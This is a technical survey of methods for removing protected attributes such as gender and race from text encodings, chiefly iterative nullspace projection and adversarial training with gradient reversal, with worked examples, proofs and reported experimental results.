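Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied vectors of 300 numbers trained on Google News articles. They took ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. The ten differences were not parallel, partly because words have stray meanings (one can "grandfather" a regulation), but a single direction accounted for most of the variation among them. Call this direction $g$, scaled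 to length 1. For each word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", they subtracted the part of its vector $v$ that lies along $g$:

$$v - (v \cdot g)\,g$$

They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word was equally close to both.

Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender also affects how close neutral words are to each other. By their measure, it accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that most of this structure remains after the deletion. They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words in the original vectors and grouped their debiased vectors into two clusters without using labels. The clusters matched the original lean of 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words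 predicted the lean of 4,000 others with 88.88% accuracy, down from 98.25% before debiasing. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

Choosing more directions by hand doesn't help much. In the blog post *Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP)*, Ravfogel and Elazar deleted the directions given by "he" and "she", "John" and "Mary", and "father" and "mother", but a linear classifier could still tell male-leaning from female-leaning words 98.7% of the time. Deleting just one direction learned from labelled words brought this down to 86%, so INLP learns every direction it deletes.

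### The algorithm

INLP needs a set of encodings with a group label for each. To use it in a text classifier, one first trains the whole network on the target task in the ordinary way, and then does the following:

1. Freeze the encoder and compute the encodings of the training texts.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute from them.
3. Project the encodings onto that classifier's nullspace, which is the set of vectors its weights turn into zero.
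4. Train a new linear classifier on the projected encodings, project again, and repeat.
5. Stop when a newly trained linear classifier does no better on held-out texts than always guessing the largest group.
6. Refit the network's final layer on the projected encodings, with the encoder still frozen.

For an attribute with two groups, the linear classifier has a single weight vector. If $w$ is that vector scaled to length 1, the projection is

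$$Px = x - (w \cdot x)\,w, \qquad P = I - ww^{\top}$$

This is the same subtraction that Bolukbasi and colleagues used, with a learned direction in place of a chosen one. Since $w \cdot Px = 0$ for every text, the classifier now gives everyone the same answer. With more than two groups, the classifier has a table of weights $W$ with one row per group, and the projection removes every direction that the rows span:

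$$P = I - W^{+}W$$

where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$. In both cases the projection moves each encoding to the nearest point in the nullspace, so no other projection onto that space changes the encodings less.

The finished classifier is $f'(x) = W' P\, enc(x)$, where $P$ combines the projections from all the rounds and $W'$ is the refitted final layer. Refitting is useful because the original layer may have relied on directions that the projection removed. The new layer can't recover them because the projection maps many encodings to the same vector. Shrinking a direction instead of deleting it would not give this protection. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) shows that a newly fitted linear layer can fully compensate for any invertible linear edit. For example, if an edit multiplied the gender direction by 0.01, the new layer could multiply its weight on that direction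 by 100.

### A worked example

Take an encoding of three numbers, $x = (2, 1, 3)$, and suppose the first attribute classifier has the weight vector $w_1 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, which already has length 1. The part of $x$ along $w_1$ is $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 + 3 \times 0 = 2$, so the projection is

$$(2, 1, 3) - 2 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, -0.6, 3)$$

Suppose the second round finds $w_2 = (0, 0, 1)$. The new vector's component along $w_2$ is 3, and subtracting $3w_2$ leaves $(0.8, -0.6, 0)$. The rank in this table is the number of independent directions in which encodings can still differ.

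| | Direction deleted | Encoding | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | (2, 1, 3) | 3 |
| Round 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.8, −0.6, 3) | 2 |
| Round 2 | (0, 0, 1) | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 1 |

After two rounds, every text's encoding is some multiple of $(0.8, -0.6, 0)$, and a third round could only turn them all into zeros. A second text with the encoding $(2.6, 1.8, -4)$ also ends up at $(0.8, -0.6, 0)$, so the final layer can no longer distinguish the two texts, even for the target task.

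### What Ravfogel and colleagues prove

For a two-group attribute, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the directions from different rounds are at right angles, as $w_1$ and $w_2$ are in the example. The proof assumes that the classifier has a convex loss and is trained by gradient descent from zero weights. For a linear classifier, each training step then adds a multiple of a training encoding to the weights, so the final weights are a sum of such multiples. In the second round, every encoding is at right angles to $w_1$, so $w_2$ is too.

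The two projections therefore combine neatly. Because $w_1 \cdot w_2 = 0$, the cross term in their product vanishes:

$$P_2P_1 = (I - w_2w_2^{\top})(I - w_1w_1^{\top}) = I - w_1w_1^{\top} - w_2w_2^{\top}$$

The order of the projections makes no difference, and applying their product twice has the same effect as applying it once, so the product is itself a projection. The result lies in both nullspaces, so the second round doesn't undo the first. If the directions were not at right angles, removing the second direction could put back some of the first. Each round removes at most one dimension, so encodings that start with rank $r$ have rank at least $r - n$ after $n$ rounds.

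Ravfogel and colleagues also limit how much one round can change the distance between two encodings. If $d$ is the distance before the round and $d_P$ the distance after it, then

$$|d - d_P| \le |w \cdot x - w \cdot x'|$$

Projection doesn't change the distance between two texts that have the same score on the deleted direction. But that direction may also carry information about the target, which the projection would then remove. In the example, the second round reduces the distance between the two texts from 7 to 0, which is consistent with the bound because they differed by 7 along $w_2$.

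In practice, multiplying dozens or hundreds of projection matrices accumulates rounding errors. The authors' fix is to add up the matrices that project onto the deleted directions, and to compute the nullspace of the sum:

$$N(w_1) \cap \dots \cap N(w_n) = N\big(w_1w_1^{\top} + \dots + w_nw_n^{\top}\big)$$

They recompute $P$ from this sum after every round and apply it to the original encodings. The formula also gives a valid projection when the proof's assumptions fail, for example because training started from random weights.

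### Linear guardedness

INLP is meant to achieve linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can predict the attribute better than always guessing the most common group. *LEACE* (2023) defines guardedness by the classifier's loss instead of its accuracy, and proves that under that definition it holds exactly when every group has the same average encoding. Comparing group averages is therefore a quick check on any removal method, since it requires no training.

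The two definitions can give different results. Suppose that one number represents each text, and that it is 0 for everyone in group A, −1 for 90% of group B and 9 for the other 10%. Both groups average 0, so a linear classifier trained with an ordinary convex loss can do no better than ignoring the number. But a cut-off at −0.5 would assign 95% of people to the right group if the groups were equally large. A nonlinear network could classify everybody correctly, since only members of group A have the value 0. A test with a standard linear classifier is therefore weak evidence of what a different kind of classifier could find.

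### The word-embedding experiment

Ravfogel and colleagues first tested INLP on the 150,000 most common words in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. They labelled 7,500 words each as male, female and neutral, based on each word's position along the direction between "he" and "she", and ran INLP for 35 rounds. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male from female words fell from 100% to 49.3%, which is about chance. The initial 100% is expected because the labels came from a linear direction, and the experiment covers only gender as defined by that direction.

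Much of the improvement over earlier methods came from learning the directions. After ten rounds of INLP, a linear classifier was 54.4% accurate, compared with 80.7% after deleting the ten directions derived from Bolukbasi and colleagues' word pairs. On Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test, INLP reduced the overlap between the clusters and the gender labels from 100% to 0.31%.

Other tests showed that much of the gender information remained. A neural network with one hidden layer still recovered the labels with 85.0% accuracy, so INLP had removed only the linear information. But a nonlinear classifier of the type Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance, so a single nonlinear test could have wrongly suggested that the information was gone. Words also kept many of their biased neighbours. For a list of professions, the correlation between a profession's original lean and the share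 of its 100 nearest neighbours that had originally leaned male or female fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Ravfogel and colleagues note that this measure may overstate the problem, since "chemist" will stay close to other scientific professions for reasons unrelated to gender.

After projection, the nearest neighbour of the first name "Robert" changed from "Richard" to "Pattinson", and that of "Sophia" became "Hagia". This suggests that the vectors lost some of the information that marks these words as men's and women's names but kept their other associations.

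### The type of classifier

The training step works with any linear classifier, and Ravfogel and colleagues used both support vector machines (SVMs) and logistic regression. The choice affects how many directions INLP has to delete. An SVM maximizes the gap between two groups, so its direction depends mainly on the points at the edges of the groups, as *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) points out. The groups can still differ a great deal in the middle after the projection.

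More generally, the best direction for predicting an attribute is usually the wrong one to delete. Suppose that gender is $z = 1$ or $z = -1$, that $n$ is some unrelated information that varies evenly between −1 and 1, and that each encoding is $(z + n,\ n)$. The best classifier subtracts the second number from the first, which gives $z$ exactly. Deleting that direction turns the encoding into

$$\left(n + \tfrac{z}{2},\ n + \tfrac{z}{2}\right)$$

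A new classifier that guesses the gender from the sign of either number is still right 75% of the time, so INLP needs a second round, which deletes everything, including $n$. The difference between the two groups' average encodings points along the first number alone, so deleting that direction instead would have left $(0, n)$, which contains no information about gender.

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) proves the same point for linear regression: INLP can delete more directions than it needs to. Ravfogel later wrote on LessWrong that the paper began as an attempt to prove INLP optimal, which turned out to be false for classification. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues had concluded from their word-embedding experiment that dozens or even hundreds of directions encode gender. The 2022 paper corrects that interpretation, having found a single direction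 in GloVe whose deletion brought linear classifiers almost to chance.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues got a similar result by deleting the difference between the average male and female vectors. One projection lowered a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, while INLP took 14 rounds to reach 50.5%. INLP is still popular, although later methods such as LEACE delete far fewer directions.

A more serious problem arises when the attribute is correlated with the target. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that an attribute classifier can then put weight on features of the target task, even if the attribute's own features suffice for perfect accuracy, because the extra features widen the margin between the groups.

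In the worked example, suppose the first number is evidence about a person's profession and the second about gender, so that the ideal direction to delete would be $(0, 1, 0)$. The learned direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ mixes the two. Two people with the encodings $(2, 1, 3)$ and $(2, -1, 3)$ have the same evidence about their profession and differ only in gender. After the projection, their encodings are $(0.8, -0.6, 3)$ and $(1.76, -1.32, 3)$. A final layer that uses only the first number gave them the same output before the projection and gives them different outputs after it. Refitting the layer can't repair this, because the first two numbers are now fixed multiples of a single number that combines profession and gender. Kumar and colleagues prove that later rounds can't reverse the damage either, and that enough further rounds can shrink the encodings to zero.

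### The number of rounds

Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds for GloVe. For the biographies, they used 100 rounds on word counts, 150 on averaged word vectors and 300 on encodings from the language model BERT. BERT's encodings have 768 numbers, so 300 rounds can delete almost two fifths of their dimensions.

The natural rule is to stop when a new linear classifier does no better than always guessing the larger group, but accuracy on a limited sample is noisy. With 1,000 held-out texts and two equal groups, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a result of 51% is no reason to continue. Progress can also be very slow. In the 2022 paper, Ravfogel and colleagues found that one round of INLP on BERT encodings of biographies reduced gender-prediction accuracy only from 99.3% to 99.0%. It took about 100 rounds to reach 53.2%, roughly the share of the larger group.

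The number of rounds needed can vary widely between attributes. *Reason to Rote* (2025) needed no more than three to bring accuracy below a 10% threshold. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tried to delete information about correctness from five language models, and after 32 rounds the AUROC was still between 0.58 and 0.75. Removing the first direction caused the largest single drop. Fixing the number of rounds in advance is therefore risky, and recording the attacker's accuracy after each round is better.

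Running too many rounds has side effects that are easy to mistake for success. After INLP, the correlation between GloVe's word similarities and human judgements on the SimLex-999 test rose from 0.373 to 0.489. Ravfogel and colleagues suggested that the vectors had contained a gender component that people ignore when judging similarity. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that most of the rise came between the 8th and 14th rounds, when linear classifiers could barely detect gender any more. When they instead removed the difference between the group averages once, followed by 34 random directions, the correlation averaged 0.478 over 500 runs, so the improvement seems to come mostly from having fewer dimensions.

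The same control, deleting an equal number of random directions, is also worth running when target accuracy falls after INLP. With many groups, each round can delete one direction per group, which quickly removes much of an encoding. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) used INLP to remove grammatical information from BERT, which had predicted words with 94% accuracy beforehand. Removing 41 types of grammatical relation took 779 projections and reduced accuracy to 8.7%. The same number of random projections reduced it to 4.7%, so the loss was not evidence that BERT had relied on grammar. Removing 12 broad parts of speech took 240 projections and reduced accuracy to 73%, compared with 90% for random projections, so that information did matter.

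It is also legitimate to stop before the attribute is completely removed. On the tweets with a skew of 0.8, Ravfogel and colleagues found that the first 180 rounds greatly narrowed the TPR gap and barely reduced sentiment accuracy. After that, both the gap and accuracy fell more sharply. They suggest choosing the number of rounds according to how much accuracy one is willing to lose. This choice should be made on separate development data, because making it on the test data would make the results look better than they are.

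### The layer

The projection belongs immediately before the final linear layer, because INLP protects an attribute only against linear classifiers. Any nonlinear layer above the projection could recover the attribute, as the small network did with the GloVe vectors, so Ravfogel and Elazar warn against putting one there.

In the tweet experiments, the network consisted of a pretrained encoder called DeepMoji, a hidden layer and a final linear layer. Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to the output of the hidden layer. If they had applied it to DeepMoji's output, the hidden layer would have come after the projection and might have recovered information about dialect.

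A projection also works only for the encodings it was fitted to. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues provide a ready-made matrix for removing gender from BERT on their code page, *nullspace projection*. They specify that it applies to layer 12 of one version of the model, on the biography dataset, and that users must refit the next linear layer. They also urge people not to treat their released word vectors as gender-neutral. Retraining the encoder or switching to a new kind of text may change the directions that reveal the attribute, so users have to run INLP again with new labels.

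### All texts or one class at a time

The basic algorithm trains each attribute classifier on all the texts, so it can miss attribute information within a class. Suppose that along some direction, female nurses average 1 and male nurses −1, while female surgeons average −1 and male surgeons 1. If all four groups are the same size, men and women both average 0 overall, and a linear classifier trained on everyone finds no difference between them along that direction. A classifier trained only on nurses could easily tell the men and women apart.

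Ravfogel and colleagues therefore use a class-by-class variant for both the tweets and the biographies. In each round, they pick one target class at random, such as nurses, and train the attribute classifier only on the texts in that class. They then apply the resulting projection to every text, so the procedure still produces a single matrix $P$, and the finished classifier doesn't need anyone's true profession as input.

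This variant aims for a linear version of class-conditional independence. If it succeeds, men and women in the same profession have the same average encoding, but the full distributions may still differ, so equalised odds is not guaranteed. It should also do less damage to the target task when the attribute and target are correlated. A gender classifier trained on all biographies can use signs of nursing as evidence that someone is a woman, and INLP would then remove some of the information that distinguishes nurses from surgeons. A classifier trained only on nurses can't use profession to predict gender, because everyone in its training data has the same profession.

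Removal should therefore stop once an attacker can no longer beat the majority guess within any profession. As with the clue-only encoding of tweets, an attacker trained on all the texts may still succeed after a perfect class-by-class removal. Continuing until that attacker fails will also delete the profession.

The variant's main weakness is small classes. If each round picks one of the 28 professions at random, each profession gets about 11 turns in 300 rounds and fewer than four in 100. Rappers have only about 900 training biographies. In 768 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate that many points perfectly even if their labels are random, so a round spent on rappers may delete a direction unrelated to gender. Stronger regularisation helps, as does deleting a direction only if its classifier beats the majority guess on held-out biographies.

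## Training an encoder against an adversary

Unlike INLP, adversarial training changes the encoder's own weights.

### The objective and the gradient-reversal layer

The network has three parts, each with its own weights: the encoder ($\theta_e$), the final classifier ($\theta_c$) and the adversary ($\theta_a$). The classifier's loss on the target task is $L_{task}$, and the adversary's loss on the protected attribute is $L_{adv}$. Both are usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. An adversary that gives each of two groups a 50% chance has a loss of about 0.69. Training looks for a solution to

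$$\min_{\theta_e,\,\theta_c}\ \max_{\theta_a}\ L_{task}(\theta_e, \theta_c) - \lambda\, L_{adv}(\theta_e, \theta_a)$$

The adversary's loss is subtracted, so the adversary maximises the expression by predicting the attribute well. The encoder minimises it by producing encodings that are useful for the target task but make the adversary's loss large. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the adversary's loss counts relative to the target task.

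Standard training software only minimises, so *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) places a gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer has no weights. It passes the encoding forward unchanged and multiplies the gradients by $-\lambda$ during backpropagation.

In one training step, a batch of texts passes through the encoder, and the classifier and the adversary each make predictions from the same encodings. The software then computes how each loss would change with each weight, and updates the weights with a step size $\mu$:

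$$\theta_c \leftarrow \theta_c - \mu \frac{\partial L_{task}}{\partial \theta_c}, \qquad \theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a - \mu \frac{\partial L_{adv}}{\partial \theta_a}, \qquad \theta_e \leftarrow \theta_e - \mu \left( \frac{\partial L_{task}}{\partial \theta_e} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_{adv}}{\partial \theta_e} \right)$$

Only the encoder receives both gradients. Suppose the task gradient for one of its weights is 0.3 and the adversary's is 0.5. The task alone would lower this weight. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the total gradient is $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$, so the weight still falls, but more slowly. With $\lambda = 1$, the total is $0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2$, so the weight rises, which raises both the adversary's loss and the task loss. With $\lambda = 0$, the adversary still learns but has no effect on the encoder.

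Papers that use a gradient reversal layer often write the total loss with a plus sign, as $L_{task} + \lambda L_{adv}$, because the layer reverses the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the encoder. Without the layer, minimizing this loss trains the encoder to reveal the attribute.

### From image domains to demographic groups

Ganin and Lempitsky wanted image classifiers to work on a new kind of picture for which they had no labels. Their adversary predicted which collection, or domain, a picture came from. A network trained on plain handwritten digits recognised 57.5% of digits blended into colour photographs. Training with the adversary raised this to 81.5%, compared with 98.9% for a network trained on labelled blended digits. The method failed to adapt a network from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers.

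Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, trained the adversary to predict a protected attribute instead of the domain. They predicted income from census records without revealing gender, and hospital readmission without revealing race. They also noted that no adversary can recover the attribute if the encoder gives every person the same encoding. Another part of the objective, such as the target task, has to penalize that solution.

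The criterion for success changed when researchers began using adversaries to remove information about groups instead of domains. In domain adaptation, the goal is accuracy on the new pictures, and a little leftover information about the domain does no harm. Ganin and Lempitsky could treat high adversary error and low task error as a sign that adaptation had worked because they could check accuracy in the new domain. When the goal is removal, any leftover information is a failure, and the adversary's error is a poor measure of how much remains.

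### What the adversary reads

An adversary can read the encoding or only the final prediction, and it can do either with or without the true class. The choice determines the fairness criterion:

| Input to the adversary | Criterion met if no adversary can beat guessing | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Demographic parity | This classifier |
| Prediction and true class | Equalised odds | This classifier |
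| Encoding | Marginal independence, hence demographic parity | Every classifier built on the encoding |
| Encoding and true class | Class-conditional independence, hence equalised odds | Every classifier built on the encoding |

The true class is needed only in training, since the finished system drops the adversary.

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, developed the versions in which the adversary receives the classifier's prediction instead of the encoding. The prediction is given as probabilities because gradients cannot pass through a yes-or-no answer. For equal opportunity, they train the adversary only on people whose true label is the favourable class. *Achieving Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2018) applies the same approach to predicting reoffending, giving the adversary either the score alone or the score with the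 true outcome. In these versions the reversed gradient also reaches the classifier's final layer, whereas in the encoding version that layer learns only from the target task.

Zhang and colleagues added a correction to the update. Let $g$ be the gradient of the task loss and $h$ that of the adversary's loss, both for the classifier's weights. They replace $g - \alpha h$, where $\alpha$ plays the role of $\lambda$, with

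$$g - \text{proj}_h\, g - \alpha h$$

The middle term removes the part of $g$ that lies along $h$. Suppose $g = (2, 1)$, $h = (1, 0)$ and $\alpha = 1$. Without the middle term, the total is $(1, 1)$, and a step in the opposite direction lowers the adversary's loss, making the protected attribute easier to predict from the classifier. With the term, the total is $(-1, 1)$, and a step in the opposite direction raises the adversary's loss.

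They tested the method on the Adult census data, aiming for equalised odds between men and women. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the error rates nearly matched:

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners correctly identified | 55.1% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| Low earners wrongly predicted to earn more | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |

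This is a case of levelling down. The model correctly identified two more of the 590 high-earning women but 222 fewer high-earning men. It also wrongly predicted a high income for 313 women, up from 120. Based on the published counts, accuracy fell for both sexes, from 92.9% to 89.4% for women and from 82.6% to 82.1% for men.

Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, make the case for reading the encoding. They imagine a company that sells encodings to buyers whose classifiers it can't inspect. If $a^*$ is the accuracy of the best possible adversary, averaged over two groups, then every classifier built on the encoding satisfies

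$$\big|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=0) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=1)\big| \le 2a^* - 1$$

The proof uses the classifier's answers to build an adversary. Suppose a classifier gives the favourable answer to 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. An adversary that guesses "group 0" when the answer is favourable and "group 1" otherwise is right 60% of the time in each group. The gap of 20 points equals $2 \times 0.6 - 1$, and the best adversary is at least as accurate as this one. A similar argument works for equalised odds if the adversary also sees the true class.

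The bound is useful only if one knows $a^*$, and training produces an adversary that may be much weaker than the best.

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022), in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, compared several ways of giving an adversary the true class, using tweets with a skew of 0.8 and biographies. Adding the class to the adversary's inputs changed little. Their own design gives the adversary one layer that all classes share and one layer per class, so it can detect different signs of gender among nurses and among surgeons. For each method, they picked the fairest model that lost at most five points of accuracy on development data. The RMS gap on tweets was 38.8 points with ordinary training, 7.1 with a standard adversary and 4.8 with the class-specific one. On biographies, where the groups combined gender with the wealth of the person's country, the gaps were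 44.5, 38.0 and 36.3, and the difference between the two adversaries was smaller than the variation between runs.

### Elazar and Goldberg's experiments

Elazar and Goldberg ran the most thorough test of whether adversarial training removes an attribute from text. Their encoder, a recurrent network with 300 units, read each tweet word by word. The classifier and the adversary each had one hidden layer of 300 units. They trained all three on 166,000 tweets, balanced for race and sentiment, and evaluated them on 10,000 others.

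During training, the adversary's accuracy soon dropped to about 50%, as hoped, and stayed there. It was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. A new attacker with the same architecture, trained on the same tweets after the encoder was frozen, recovered race 56.0% of the time. On another 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker reached 59.7%. Attacker accuracy without adversarial training was 64.5%, so the method removed a good part of the information but far from all of it. Sentiment accuracy fell from 67.4% to 64.7%.

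Adversarial training also reduced leakage on other tasks without eliminating it. When the encoder was trained to predict whether a tweet mentions another user, leakage of race fell from 71.5% to 63.1% with no loss of accuracy. In a second collection, with tweets by 436 users of known age and gender, leakage fell only from 60.1% to 58.5% for gender and from 59.4% to 57.3% for age, and target accuracy fell by about two points.

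Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary. They gave it up to 8,000 hidden units, varied $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 5, and trained up to ten adversaries at once from different random starting weights. Some of their results for sentiment and race were:

| Adversary | Sentiment, balanced | Race leakage, balanced | Sentiment, skew 0.8 | Race leakage, skew 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 64.5% | 79.5% | 73.5% |
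| Standard (300 units, λ = 1) | 64.7% | 56.0% | 76.8% | 60.6% |
| 8,000 units | 65.0% | 57.1% | 73.6% | 68.7% |
| λ = 3 | 65.8% | 60.2% | 71.5% | 62.0% |
| λ = 5 | 50.0% | – | 50.0% | – |
| Two adversaries | 62.4% | 57.4% | 70.6% | 70.8% |
| Five adversaries | 63.8% | 54.8% | 71.5% | 58.6% |

A bigger adversary or a larger $\lambda$ did not reduce the leakage of race in either dataset. At $\lambda = 5$ the sentiment classifier did no better than guessing. Five adversaries gave the lowest leakage, but sentiment accuracy stayed at chance for the first five passes through the data. With ten adversaries, the network never learned the task.

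No setting worked in every case. The value of $\lambda$ that ruined the sentiment classifier gave the lowest leakage for age, 53.2%, but it also reduced target accuracy from 74.7% to 69.0%. An adversary with 5,000 units left age slightly easier to recover than no adversary. Some of these differences are probably noise. Each leakage figure has a standard error of about half a percentage point from the size of the evaluation set alone, so the drop from 56.0% to 54.8% is not strong evidence that five adversaries work better than one.

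Elazar and Goldberg tested whether the leak came from overfitting, with the encoder hiding race only in the tweets it had trained on. They ruled this out by attacking the training tweets, where race was still recoverable. They also swapped parts between a leaky encoder and a guarded one. Guarded word vectors with a leaky recurrent network gave a leakage of 67.8%, while leaky word vectors with a guarded network gave 59.3%, so most of the leak came from the recurrent network, which combines words into a sentence. Rare words also contributed. The tweets for which nearly every attacker predicted race correctly contained less common words, such as "Naw" and "Bestfrand", which may have appeared too rarely in training for the encoder to learn to hide them.

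On balanced data, an encoding with no trace of race guarantees demographic parity but not equalised odds. The proof in the paper's appendix is meant to establish both, but the step to equalised odds fails. For example, an encoding could give the true sentiment of every SAE tweet and the result of a coin toss for every AAE tweet. Half of each group gets each value, so the encoding reveals nothing about dialect, yet a classifier that uses it is right about every SAE tweet and only half of the AAE ones.

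### How an adversary can fail while the attribute remains

An adversary must keep adapting because the encoder changes at every step. For example, an encoder might represent each tweet as a single number, $+1$ for AAE and $-1$ for SAE. The adversary learns to predict "AAE" when the number is positive. The encoder can then raise the adversary's loss by flipping the signs, and flip them back once the adversary has learned the new rule. The adversary is right only about half the time during training, even though an attacker trained on the frozen encodings would always be right.

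In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) tried penalizing the encoder for the probability that the adversary assigned to the correct group. When there were two groups, the encoder learned to make the adversary predict the wrong one, and a new attacker could still recover the attribute.

The strength of the adversary also affects what the encoder can learn. For a logistic adversary with weights $w$, which gives probability $p$ to group 1, the gradient that goes back to the encoding is

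$$\frac{\partial L_{adv}}{\partial h} = (p - z)\, w$$

where $h$ is the encoding and $z$ is 1 for members of group 1 and 0 for the others. If the adversary is 99% sure and right, $p - z$ is only $-0.01$, so the encoder gets almost no signal. If the adversary has learned nothing, $w$ points in an arbitrary direction and the signal is useless. Edwards and Storkey describe this as the key issue in training. They tried pausing the adversary's updates when its accuracy passed about 90% and the encoder's when it fell below about 60%, which sometimes helped. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) stabilises the interaction by dampening it, but warns that a strong attacker may still find what a weak adversary missed.

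Large values of $\lambda$ can also make the encoder abandon the target task. Doing so raises the target loss by at most about 0.69, the loss of a classifier that guesses between two equally common classes. The adversary's loss, however, has no upper limit. If the encoder lowers the probability that the adversary assigns to the correct group from 0.5 to 0.1, the adversary's loss rises by 1.6, which changes the objective by 8 when $\lambda = 5$. This probably explains part of the collapse that Elazar and Goldberg saw.

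### Later remedies

Several adversaries are of little use if they all learn the same thing. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, added a penalty that makes them differ. If $A_i$ holds the values in the hidden layer of adversary $i$ for a batch of tweets, the penalty is

$$\lambda_{diff} \sum_{i \ne j} \big\| A_i^{\top} A_j \big\|_F^2$$

which is zero when the features of different adversaries are at right angles. They trained on tweets with a skew of 0.8, tested on balanced ones, and averaged over ten runs. The encoder was DeepMoji, kept frozen, with two trainable layers on top.

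| | Sentiment accuracy | TPR gap, happy | TPR gap, sad | Leakage from encoding | Leakage from output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.6% | 31.8 | 48.4 | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 | 28.6 | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 | 31.8 | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Three diverse adversaries | 74.5% | 8.4 | 24.7 | 84.5% | 61.1% |

Diversity among the adversaries narrowed the gaps between dialect groups and made results more consistent across runs. Every adversary raised accuracy and cut the gaps, but a linear attacker could still read dialect from the encoding about as well as before. The final layer had come to rely less on dialect. This helps someone who uses the classifier as it stands, but if they pass the encodings on to others, a new classifier could pick up the dialect again.

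Han and colleagues attribute the leakage partly to the frozen encoder. Freezing can't be the whole explanation, because INLP reduced the same measure to 66.6% with DeepMoji also frozen. The measure does favor INLP, however, since it uses a linear attacker, which INLP is designed to guard against.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues changed the encoder's goal instead. They reward it for making the adversary uncertain, by maximising the entropy of the adversary's answer:

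$$L_{task} - \lambda_1 H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p \ln p - (1-p) \ln (1-p)$$

Entropy is highest at $p = 0.5$ and is the same for 0.9 and 0.1, so flipping the groups does not increase it. The scrubber is a small two-layer network placed between a fine-tuned BERT and the classifier. On the race and sentiment tweets, an attacker's F1 score for race was 81.7 after ordinary fine-tuning and 58.2 after scrubbing, where 50 is chance. The F1 score for sentiment fell from 76.9 to 72.9. For gender and age in the second tweet collection, the attacker's score fell to about chance and performance on the target task did not drop.

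Scrubbing removed more information about race than Elazar and Goldberg's adversarial training did, but BERT had more to begin with, and more remained afterwards. Race leakage was still 8.2 points above chance, compared with 4.8 for five adversaries on the recurrent network. Scrubbing also protects only the scrubber's output, and race could still be predicted from BERT's own vector with an F1 score of 69.7. The result on biographies is hard to use because the job titles were probably still in the text. The model predicted occupation with an F1 score of 99.9, while Han and colleagues got 81.5% accuracy from BERT.

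Another practical obstacle is that few datasets have a group label for every text. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Decoupling Adversarial Training for Fair NLP*, compute the two losses on different data:

$$\min_{\theta_e,\,\theta_c}\ \max_{\theta_a}\ \sum_{i \in D_{task}} L_{task}(i) - \lambda \sum_{j \in D_{adv}} L_{adv}(j)$$

The texts in $D_{task}$ need only target labels, and those in $D_{adv}$ need only group labels. On the skewed tweets, training with 10% of the group labels gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and TPR gap as training with all of them. With 1%, the gap still narrowed, but with a larger loss of accuracy. Race labels from a separate hate-speech dataset, which recorded "white" or "other" instead of dialect, worked less well than 1% of the dialect labels, though some models still halved the gap with accuracy close to the original. The experiment measured gaps,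 not leakage, so it does not establish that so few labels are enough to remove the attribute.

### Recent use with transformer models

Recent work still uses gradient reversal with current text encoders, largely in its original form. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) applies it to hiring scores predicted from biographies. The study trains an encoder on top of embeddings from nine pretrained models, with one output for the score and an adversary for gender. It tests biographies with and without their gendered words, and chooses $\lambda$ by comparing the best available combinations of accuracy and fairness. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) adds an adversary to the language model RoBERTa, which also learns to mark the words that justify its answer, and varies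 the adversary's weight between 0 and 1. *FairNVT* (2026), which removes attributes by adding noise, uses adversarial debiasing and INLP as baselines on Bias in Bios, with BERT frozen.

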